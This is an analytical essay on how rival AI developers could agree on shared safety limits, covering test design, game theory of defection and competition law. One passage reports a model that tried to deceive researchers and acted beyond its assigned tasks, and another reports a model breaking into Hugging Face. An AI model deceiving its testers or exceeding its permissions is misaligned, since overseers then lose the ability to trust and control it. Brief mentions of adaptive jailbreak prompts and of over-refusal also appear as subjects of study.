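Outsiders also can't tell much about how a model behaves from its developer's written bans, however many there are. xAI already prohibited the sexualisation of children when Grok produced sexualised images of minors (Bloomberg Law, *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails*, 2026). DeepSeek's policies covered the most risk categories in the 2024 comparison, but its R1 model scored only 0.48 out of 1 on a Stanford test, in results published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.93 and xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.40. The companies have since replaced these models.

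### Turning a phrase into a rule

If the companies agreed only to "no serious help with biological weapons", nobody could tell whether they had kept the agreement. Drafters would also have to specify the forbidden act, the users and products covered, the exceptions, the test, the passing score and the remedy for violations.

To define the forbidden act, the companies have to separate help from information. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to do this in its guidance for a common safety test. A model may give generic, high-level information, but it may not supply hard-to-find dangerous knowledge or assemble public facts into a plan of action. On that basis, the rule might forbid any instructions, planning or troubleshooting beyond common knowledge that would help someone make, obtain or release a biological weapon. It should apply whatever reason the user gives,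 since a model can't verify reasons.

The rule also has to cover every way of accessing the model. If it applied only to the chatbot, a company could comply while leaving the same model unguarded for software developers who use it through a cloud provider. For models with public weights, the rule could require that the model still lack the dangerous knowledge after a stated amount of fine-tuning, which is roughly what *Deep Ignorance* measured.

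Vaccine researchers need answers that the general public should not get. Anthropic has a verification programme for life scientists, and OpenAI grants exceptions to partners case by case. A shared rule could limit these answers to named researchers at institutions with biosafety oversight and require each company to keep a record of what those researchers ask.

An outside body would keep a secret set of test questions written by biosecurity specialists. Half would be harmful requests, some blunt, some disguised or spread over a long conversation. The other half would be harmless requests that look similar, such as a student asking how a vaccine works. The tester would use the product as customers get it, including its filters, and specialists would grade the answers without knowing which company's model wrote them. The number of questions depends on how rare a violation the test has to catch.

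The pass mark then determines whether a model passes. In an invented example, a test with 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless requests allows at most two seriously helpful answers to the harmful requests (0.1%) and at most 40 refusals of the harmless ones (2%). A model with one harmful answer and 30 wrongful refusals would pass. A model with six harmful answers would fail, however helpful it is to students, and so would a model that gives no harmful answers but refuses 300 harmless requests.

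Without the ceiling on wrongful refusals, a company could meet the rule by blocking every question that contains the word "virus". The ceiling makes the rule harder to meet, because a stricter filter usually blocks more legitimate requests along with the harmful ones. It also protects careful companies from losing biology students to a rival that filters less.

Existing policies penalise only users, so a shared limit has to include consequences for the company. In this example, a company whose model fails would immediately tell the other signatories and restrict detailed biology answers to verified researchers. It would have 14 days (again an invented figure) to repair the model and have it retested with new questions. If the model failed again, the restriction would stay.

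### AILuminate, an attempt at a common test

Staff of Google, Meta and Nvidia have already worked with many other contributors on a shared test of outputs, the AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons. MLCommons is a non-profit that grew out of a project to measure the speed of AI systems, and its board includes academics and people from large and small companies.

The benchmark covers twelve hazards in three groups. The physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. The non-physical hazards are non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy and intellectual property. Sexual content and specialised advice (on health, law, money or elections) are classed as contextual because whether they are harmful depends on the product.

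Version 1.0 has 24,000 prompts, which MLCommons bought from three suppliers. Developers can practise on 12,000 of them, while MLCommons keeps the other 12,000 secret and uses them for grading. Each half has 1,000 prompts per hazard. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright, and others imitate a user who knows a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A group of AI models judges the answers together, and people check a small share of the judgments. MLCommons also keeps secret which models are in the group, so that no company can use them to filter its own system's answers and get a perfect score without being perfectly safe.

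A system's score is the percentage of its answers that violate the standard. For every grade except the top one, MLCommons divides this score by a reference system's score. It builds the reference from the two safest models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, taking the worse of their two scores. The right-hand column below assumes, for illustration, that the reference violates the standard on 2% of prompts.

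| Grade | Requirement | Share of violating answers in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers violate the standard | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's score | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference's score | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | From one and a half to three times the reference's score | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | Three times the reference's score or more | 6% or more |

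In this example, a "Good" system could give nearly 360 violating answers to the 12,000 secret prompts. The scale also shifts as small open models become safer, so a company's grade can fall even if its product hasn't changed. A moving scale encourages progress, but a binding agreement would need a fixed numerical limit, at least for the worst hazards.

In the first results, from MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned "Very Good" and OpenAI's GPT-4o earned "Good". Google's small open model Gemma 2 did better than the company's flagship, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer frontier models also earned these two grades in ordinary use, but their defences weakened under deliberate attack, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

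Version 1.0 doesn't test models against skilled attackers, so a good grade is little evidence that a model can resist them. In a side study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the testing company PRISM Eval used a program that repeatedly adjusted its prompts to the target model. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons has since drafted a separate benchmark for such attacks. Version 1.0 also tests models with one question at a time, so it misses dangers that build up over a conversation. It covers English and French, with Chinese and Hindi still in development.

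The overall grade can hide a serious failure. A system that answered 50 of the 1,000 weapons prompts and no others would violate the standard on only 0.4% of all prompts, which is "Very Good" in the example above. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, and a shared limit on weapons should use the weapons grade. The benchmark sets no limit on wrongful refusals, so a system that refused everything would be "Excellent". It also checks whether medical or legal advice includes a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is right.

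Small differences between companies' grades may mean nothing. MLCommons tuned its judges to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so they wrongly flag many safe ones. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error can span more than one grade.

### Why capability thresholds are hard to compare

An output test measures a product with its safeguards on, while the thresholds in safety frameworks concern what the underlying model could do for someone who got past those safeguards.

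OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set its "High" threshold for biology at the point where a model gives a person with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. It measured this help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework set its first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at the point where a model's help to people with low to medium resources adds to expected harm on a severe scale in a set of reference scenarios.

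OpenAI's definition is based on the user's training and Google's on the user's resources, so a wealthy group without scientists might count under one and not the other. OpenAI asked whether the person could create the threat at all, while Google considered expected harm, which also depends on how likely an attack is and how many people it would hurt. A model that helped many amateurs make a weak agent could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Google's.

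The companies also differ in what they do when the evidence is unclear. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology as a precaution, without firm proof that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In August Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level, which Google sets below its actual threshold. Nobody could tell from these two announcements which model was more dangerous. Some frameworks let a company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without those safeguards.

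Companies could keep their own definitions and still agree to run one common trial. For example, an evaluator could give the same harmless stand-in task to people with the same basic training, let some use the model and others only a search engine, and publish the difference in their results. Each company would then have to say how large a difference would cross its own threshold.

### Whose values a common rule would carry

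Common output rules could force one view of acceptable speech on everyone, and existing policies give grounds for this worry. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* traces some bans in Chinese companies' policies, such as the one on "subverting state power", to Chinese regulations, and describes them as censorship. Western policies also have biases. In Klyman's count, 26 of the 30 policies banned misinformation, while fewer named harm to children. He takes this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm.

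If all the large developers adopted the same rule, lawful but unpopular material might be hard to get from any leading model. In the US, the First Amendment would offer little protection because it restrains the government, not private companies, though a rule adopted under official pressure might be open to challenge. A test that looks neutral can also reflect particular values. MLCommons' team was international, but it wrote its standard in line with US cultural norms and held no public comment period.

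Supporters of common rules can reply that a shared minimum leaves companies free to set their own rules on everything else. AILuminate works partly in this way. Its ten physical and non-physical hazards form a baseline for all models, but a company can leave out the hazards of sexual content or specialised advice if they aren't relevant to its product. Two companies could likewise sign a rule on biological weapons and still disagree about erotica and election leaflets.

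This reply is convincing for a very short list, but weaker for AILuminate's whole baseline, which includes hate and defamation, where even democracies have quite different laws. A short list may also grow. Once the companies have a common test and people to run it, adding another hazard takes little extra work, and governments would know where to send their requests. The ceiling on wrongful refusals offers some protection, provided the harmless half of the test includes lawful requests that a nervous company would like to block, such as a historian's questions about old weapons programmes or a novelist's questions about an abuser.

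## Why a company gains by breaking a shared limit

Companies can break a limit even after they have agreed on it and written it down precisely. A company that breaks a limit while its rivals keep it often earns more than they do, and everyone who signs knows this. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps work out when such an agreement can last.

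### A single decision by two companies

Suppose two developers of about equal size, A and B, agree not to train on consumers' chats without clear consent. Each then decides in private whether to comply. The payoffs below are invented profit figures, with A's first in each pair.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A breaks it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A earns 3 by keeping it too and 5 by breaking it, because breaking it lets A train on data that B has given up and win some of B's customers. If B breaks the limit, A earns nothing by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. A therefore does better by breaking the limit whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both break it and earn 1 each, though each would have earned 3 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

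A promise made beforehand doesn't help, because it doesn't change the payoffs. A fine of more than 2 would help if it were certain to be imposed, since a company that broke the limit alone would then end up with less than 3. But rivals who want to fine each other have to consider competition law, and they still have to catch the offender.

### Repeated decisions and slow discovery

Real companies face this choice repeatedly. Suppose A and B decide every quarter whether to keep the limit. Each keeps it until it discovers that the other has broken it, then breaks it every quarter from then on. Let d be the value a company places today on one unit of profit next quarter, for example 0.9.

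A company that always keeps the limit earns 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A company that breaks it earns 5 in the first quarter and 1 in every later quarter, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Keeping the limit pays at least as well if

d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the extra profit a company makes by cheating for one quarter. The denominator is the drop in its quarterly profit once the other company retaliates.

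This assumes that B finds out within one quarter. If B needs k quarters, A earns 5 in each of those quarters before its profit drops to 1, and the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 0.5.

| Quarters until discovery (k) | Smallest d at which both keep the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

A company's d depends on how much it discounts future money and how likely it thinks the contest is to continue. A company that discounts future money at 10% a year and is sure the contest will continue has a quarterly d of about 0.98, which is high enough for the agreement to survive even if discovery took seven years. If the company instead sees a one-in-five chance each quarter that a rival will pull ahead for good, or that the government will step in, its d falls to about 0.78. B would then have to discover the breach within two quarters for the agreement to survive.

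Some executives think the contest could change abruptly. Dario Amodei fears that AI may soon be able to build more powerful versions of itself without human involvement, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Anyone who expects the contest to be decided within a year or two has little reason to fear retaliation after that. The people who take the technology most seriously may therefore find it hardest to trust one another's promises.

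Breaches of data limits usually take longer to discover than breaches of output limits, so the same two companies could keep to an output limit while breaking a data limit.

Inspections don't have to catch every breach. If an inspector has a chance m of discovering a breach in any quarter, a company will keep the limit when d ≥ 1/(1 + m). With no inspections, no company that discounts the future at all would keep it. A one-in-four chance of discovery lowers the required d from 1 to 0.8, and doubling that chance lowers it only to 0.67, so the first inspections help most. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that the company had begun to host outside assessors on its premises. People on site may notice a breach sooner than people reading published reports.

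Permanent retaliation is a poor rule when the evidence is unclear, because one misread test would end the agreement. If two companies can't agree on who has exceeded a limit, neither knows when to retaliate. The choice of metric can cause such a disagreement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits on AI development that would use perplexity as a shared metric. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Comparing the per-token scores directly would therefore make Anthropic look closer to the limit than it is.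 Measuring perplexity per character would remove this distortion, and Pachocki also proposed using other measurements.

Retaliation can also hurt people outside the companies. If one company breaks a limit that protects the public, the other retaliates by breaking it too, which puts the public at more risk. A safer punishment would be to shut the offender out of something useful, such as the warnings that members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange.

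### When each company prefers to keep the limit

Now suppose a company that breaks the limit alone earns 2 instead of 5, and the other payoffs stay the same. A does best by keeping the limit if B keeps it, and by breaking it if B breaks it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

Here, A's choice depends on how confident it is that B will keep the limit. If A thinks B will keep it with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from keeping the limit and 2p + (1 − p) from breaking it. Keeping it is at least as good as breaking it when p is 0.5 or higher. Neither company needs to threaten the other, and inspections serve mainly to reassure them. In the original game, A's expected payoff is 3p from keeping the limit and 4p + 1 from breaking it, so A does better by breaking it however much it trusts B.

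Filtering texts on enhancing pathogens out of training data looks like a stag hunt, or a game where cooperation is even easier, because a company gives up so little by doing it. A ban on seriously helpful answers about biological weapons is similar for most developers. Limits on using consumer chats and agreements to hold back a powerful model fit the prisoner's dilemma, because the data or the extra months are worth most to a company when its rivals go without. The shared training opt-out for websites could change from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma if most sites opted out, because companies would then have much more to gain by ignoring it.

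Companies' stated intentions don't show whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In September 2026 Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), which summarised a Bloomberg report. A company in a stag hunt would say this sincerely, but one in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say it, because it gains when its rivals slow down, whether or not it does so itself.

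### A model of the race

The two-company game leaves out the number of rivals and how close they are to one another. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models both. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

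A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a small amount of safety raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it also slightly raises the risk of disaster in the one case in n in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity increases. A larger μ raises it, because capability then decides the race and a team gains little by giving up safety.

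Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

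Knowing rivals' progress adds to the danger because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. If its lead is large, it can be careful without being overtaken. The lead is usually smaller when there are more teams.

There are exceptions. Adding teams can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. Knowing everyone's capability can also be safer than teams knowing only their own when enmity and the importance of skill are both low.

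A company has to know whether its rivals are keeping the limit, but it can know that without learning how capable their next models are. An inspector could report compliance and keep the rest confidential, so the case for inspections is compatible with the result about information. OpenAI, however, has chosen to make the history of its perplexity scores public, so that developers can move towards measuring progress in the same way, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes. In the model, publishing such scores could speed up a close race, but Armstrong and colleagues also recognise that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

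The percentages are not forecasts, because the model simplifies the competition between developers. Its race has a finish line, whereas real developers may keep overtaking one another indefinitely. Being careful always slows its teams down, but an AI system that reliably follows instructions is also a better product. The model has no customers, courts or regulators, and all its teams dislike one another equally. Armstrong and colleagues mention several of these simplifications, and suggest that teams could reduce the danger by agreeing on common aims or merging. Merging frontier developers would create other problems, including a great concentration of power.

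### Five conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield ask what would make companies more willing to cooperate. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They start from a table of payoffs like the one above and derive five conditions, one for each quantity that affects a company's decision.

| Condition | What changes in the two-company example | What could bring it about |
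|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company thinks the other more likely to keep the limit | Openness about plans and actions |
| Shared upside | The 3 for keeping the limit together rises | Customers who pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | The 0 for keeping it alone rises | The same customers, who reward a careful company even when its rival is careless |
| Low advantage | The 5 for breaking it alone falls | Fines and liability for harm |
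| Shared downside | The 1 for breaking it together falls | Fines that hit every offender |

The conditions depend on one another. When a company has less to gain from cheating, others can trust it more, and so they expect more from cooperation. Distrust spreads in the same way. Nearly level rivals have more to gain by cheating, so a close race makes cooperation harder.

Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they too profit from being first. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and the market already make those companies pay for much of the harm they cause. They consider these pressures weaker for AI, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it.

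The conditions show which changes would help, but not how large they must be. In the original example, raising trust has no effect until the payoff for being the only company to break the limit falls from 5 to below 3, or the payoff for being the only one to keep it rises above 1.

Making the outcome worse for both companies if they both break the limit can also backfire. Suppose that outcome is so dangerous that each company gets −1 instead of 1. A company should then keep the limit only if it thinks there is at most a one in three chance that its rival will keep it. If it trusts the rival more than that, it does better to break the limit and rely on the rival's caution. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that in games of this kind, more trust gives a company less reason to cooperate. Fear of a common disaster is therefore not enough to make companies cooperate.

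Askell and colleagues list other weaknesses in their argument. Companies can cooperate to different degrees, defect without meaning to, or disagree about what the agreement required. The argument also depends on the first company having at least a moderate advantage, but a latecomer can sometimes do better by copying the leader's research. They mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They don't believe this but use it as a worst case, and they warn that treating companies this way can lead them to act that way.

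### Rival clauses, costs and investors

Safety frameworks already account for the possibility that rivals will not cooperate. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and still kept its safeguards at a more protective level.

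Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the framework to its newest model and linking to the April 2025 announcement. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

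The clause resembles the retaliation in the repeated game, but it is milder and more public. A developer has less to gain by cheating if it knows its rivals will respond by relaxing their own rules. However, OpenAI's clause covers any frontier developer, including one that never signed an agreement. If such a company released a dangerous model, every signatory with a similar clause would have a reason to loosen its safeguards. Each signatory would also judge for itself whether a rival's safeguards were comparable.

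Safeguards can slow a company enough to make cheating tempting. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A rival that skipped similar monitoring could do about a fifth more work on the same chips. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, and says its own pause in training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage.

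Investors probably add to the pressure. Developers need outside money for computing, and a company that delays a model just before a funding round has less growth to show. Investors can also set deadlines. When SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed in 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, it kept the right to halve the sum if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. That condition concerned OpenAI's legal form, so it is only indirect evidence that investors weaken safeguards.

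A company listed on the stock market reports its results every quarter, so every shareholder can see what a delay costs. Listing also brings legal duties that may help an agreement, because a listed company that tells investors it follows a safety rule, and secretly doesn't, risks a fraud case. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit, so their shareholders would find it harder to sue over a costly precaution.

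### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement among the leading companies achieves less if outsiders can soon offer equally capable models. On 3 December 2026, Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. He estimated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

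Other estimates vary with the tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of capabilities. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates a lag of about two to three and a half months in mid-2026, but it and Raschka both use scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, so their estimates are not independent. An earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the lag on unfamiliar tasks may be longer than three months.

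If the leading companies stopped at some level of capability and open developers continued at their recent pace, open models would reach that level in about three months. They might take longer, because open developers learn from the leaders' published work and sometimes train on answers from the leaders' models. But once the weights of those open models were public, the leaders could not make anyone keep the limit.

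This weakens the agreement among the signatories. Suppose an outsider takes so many customers that two companies that both keep the limit each earn 2 instead of 3. The smallest d then rises from 0.5 to (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. If the outsider also reduces the lone cheat's profit from 5 to 4, the smallest d is 0.67. In either case, a signatory needs more patience. If companies earn no more when both keep the limit than when both break it, no amount of patience is enough.

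Broad membership is hard to get even among the closed developers. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted in October 2026 that OpenAI would soon learn how hard it is to get them all to agree on a pace.

Some limits depend much less than others on what companies outside the agreement do. A promise not to train on customers' chats protects those customers whatever a Chinese developer does, and a company that refuses to make sexual images of real people still protects those its own users would have targeted. Outsiders most weaken a limit on help with weapons, because an attacker needs only one capable model. Even then, a three-month delay can be useful if vaccine makers or software companies use the time to prepare.

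### Companies that hold back alone

In a strict prisoner's dilemma, no company would hold back without an agreement, yet several did in 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. In tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

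OpenAI gave up something by holding the model back, since it had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. But the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers don't want an agent that lies to them and opens apps without permission. The episode is better evidence that a company will withhold a faulty product than that it will withhold a dangerous one that works well.

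OpenAI's earlier pause was a harder choice. In August it suspended its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). But it did so only after one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, when carrying on would have risked another scandal.

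Anthropic had had no such incident when it delayed its next model. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Landymore reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. These steps are stronger evidence of restraint, although neither lasts long. They also fit the race model, in which a leader that is some way ahead of its rivals can take more safety precautions. A company may also hope that a visible sacrifice will persuade its rivals to do the same, which makes sense in a stag hunt.

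Lawsuits can also make carelessness expensive. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. Bad publicity may have mattered as much as the suit. In the two-company example, liability removes the gain from breaking the limit alone once a company expects to pay more than 2 in damages for doing so. That is plausible where a lawyer can point to a victim, a conversation and a product. It is less plausible for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes, as Askell and colleagues note.

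Customers who pay for safety could reduce what a company gains by breaking a limit, even if no court enforces it. The evidence is clearest for the confidentiality promises that business customers obtained, but those customers were protecting themselves. Askell and colleagues compare AI with a car whose faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver. A driver will pay for good brakes partly out of self-interest, but a bank gains almost nothing when its chatbot refuses to help a stranger make a virus. Customers give limits on weapons the least support because those limits mostly protect people who never bought the product.

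## What competition law lets rival companies agree

A shared safety limit lasts longer if the companies can inspect one another and punish whoever breaks it. But the limit, the inspections and the punishments all require agreements between competitors, and competition law (antitrust law in the United States) forbids many such agreements, whatever their purpose.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must prove that the companies made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably.

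Courts look for a shared commitment to a common plan, which they can infer from what the companies did, so the agreement doesn't have to be written or secret. Companies that watch each other and independently do the same thing have not agreed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint that described little more than parallel behaviour. A developer can therefore delay a model because it saw a rival do so, but it takes a much greater legal risk if it first tells the rival "we will wait if you will" and the rival accepts.

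Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", including price fixing, dividing up customers and limiting output. Companies can't defend such an agreement by showing that they meant well. "Output" here means what an industry supplies to its customers, so a rule against helping with weapons isn't an output restriction merely because it limits what a model may write.

Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, usually with evidence that the companies have power over their market. The companies then offer a justification, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same thing. Plaintiffs usually lose at the first step, though they might find that step easier against companies that make most of the leading models.

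Companies have to justify an agreement by its benefit to competition, which is awkward for safety agreements. An engineers' association once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, concludes that courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for one industry. He allows that they might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who were never customers. Even a company that expects to win has reason to avoid a lawsuit, since successful private plaintiffs collect three times their losses and state attorneys general can sue regardless of what the federal government decides.

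### From a shared warning to a joint pause

If a company warned its rivals about a prompt that gets past every leading model's safeguards, a court would apply the rule of reason. It would find little to object to, because the warning would improve every company's product without restricting any of them. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

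The legal risk comes from what companies exchange beyond the safety warning itself. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a law firm's review, describes the Justice Department's view that sharing information can by itself violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, even if the companies never agree on prices and share only aggregated data. A warning that also gave the affected model's launch date, or the computing power behind it, would help rivals predict each other's plans. An article in ProMarket, a competition-policy publication, argues that an alliance of AI companies sharing sensitive information risks breaking the law for similar reasons.

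The warnings about model copying that Bloomberg reported in April are fairly safe under competition law as long as each company decides for itself which accounts to close. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to serve a named Chinese developer, a court could treat the agreement as a joint boycott.

Common tests are also usually lawful, but tests of unreleased models show each company what its rival is about to sell. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they did so for fear of regulators, and the International Center for Law & Economics cited that analysis in its comments on competition guidance. This is a guess, and the companies could equally have been protecting trade secrets. An outside tester that gave each company only its own results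 would address both concerns.

A shared rule is harder to classify, because companies that adopt a product standard also agree not to sell products that fail it. Courts normally apply the rule of reason to standards. A shared ban on detailed help with biological weapons should survive, since very few lawful customers lose anything and the companies still compete on everything else. A shared ban on erotica would be riskier, because it would remove something adults lawfully buy and some developers want to sell. The companies could defend a shared limit on training on users' chats by arguing that better privacy improves the product, but a plaintiff could answer that they should compete on privacy instead.

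A joint pause carries the most legal risk. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to challenge. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test still halts another company's product. If the companies sign a formal pact, a court could treat it as a plain restriction of output and condemn it without considering the safety arguments.

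Felstead also points out that the parts of a pact that would make it work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, would prove that an agreement exists. Companies can make a pause vague enough to be lawful, but then nobody can tell who has defected.

### The European test

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" whose object or effect is to restrict competition. A concerted practice is looser than an agreement, and companies can commit one by exchanging plans and then acting on what they learned. The article expressly mentions limits on technical development, so a joint slowdown would be an obvious target.

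European authorities must consider a justification even for a serious restriction, unlike a US court applying the per se rule. The companies must show that the agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains. A narrow rule on weapons could plausibly meet these conditions, but a general slowdown would have trouble meeting the last two.

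In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. Their cars met the legal minimum, but the companies had agreed not to compete by going beyond it. AI developers that adopted a common safety minimum would need to remain free to exceed it, and probably to advertise that they do.

### The Buist lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (which makes Grok) in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* are users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and seek triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

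The plaintiffs' case starts with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Dario Amodei published on 12 September that called for "industry-wide coordination" to limit the rate of AI progress. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports the complaint's account of the response. Within about an hour, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman then agreed and committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan, and Demis Hassabis called the essay the right path forward. The complaint also alleges that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July.

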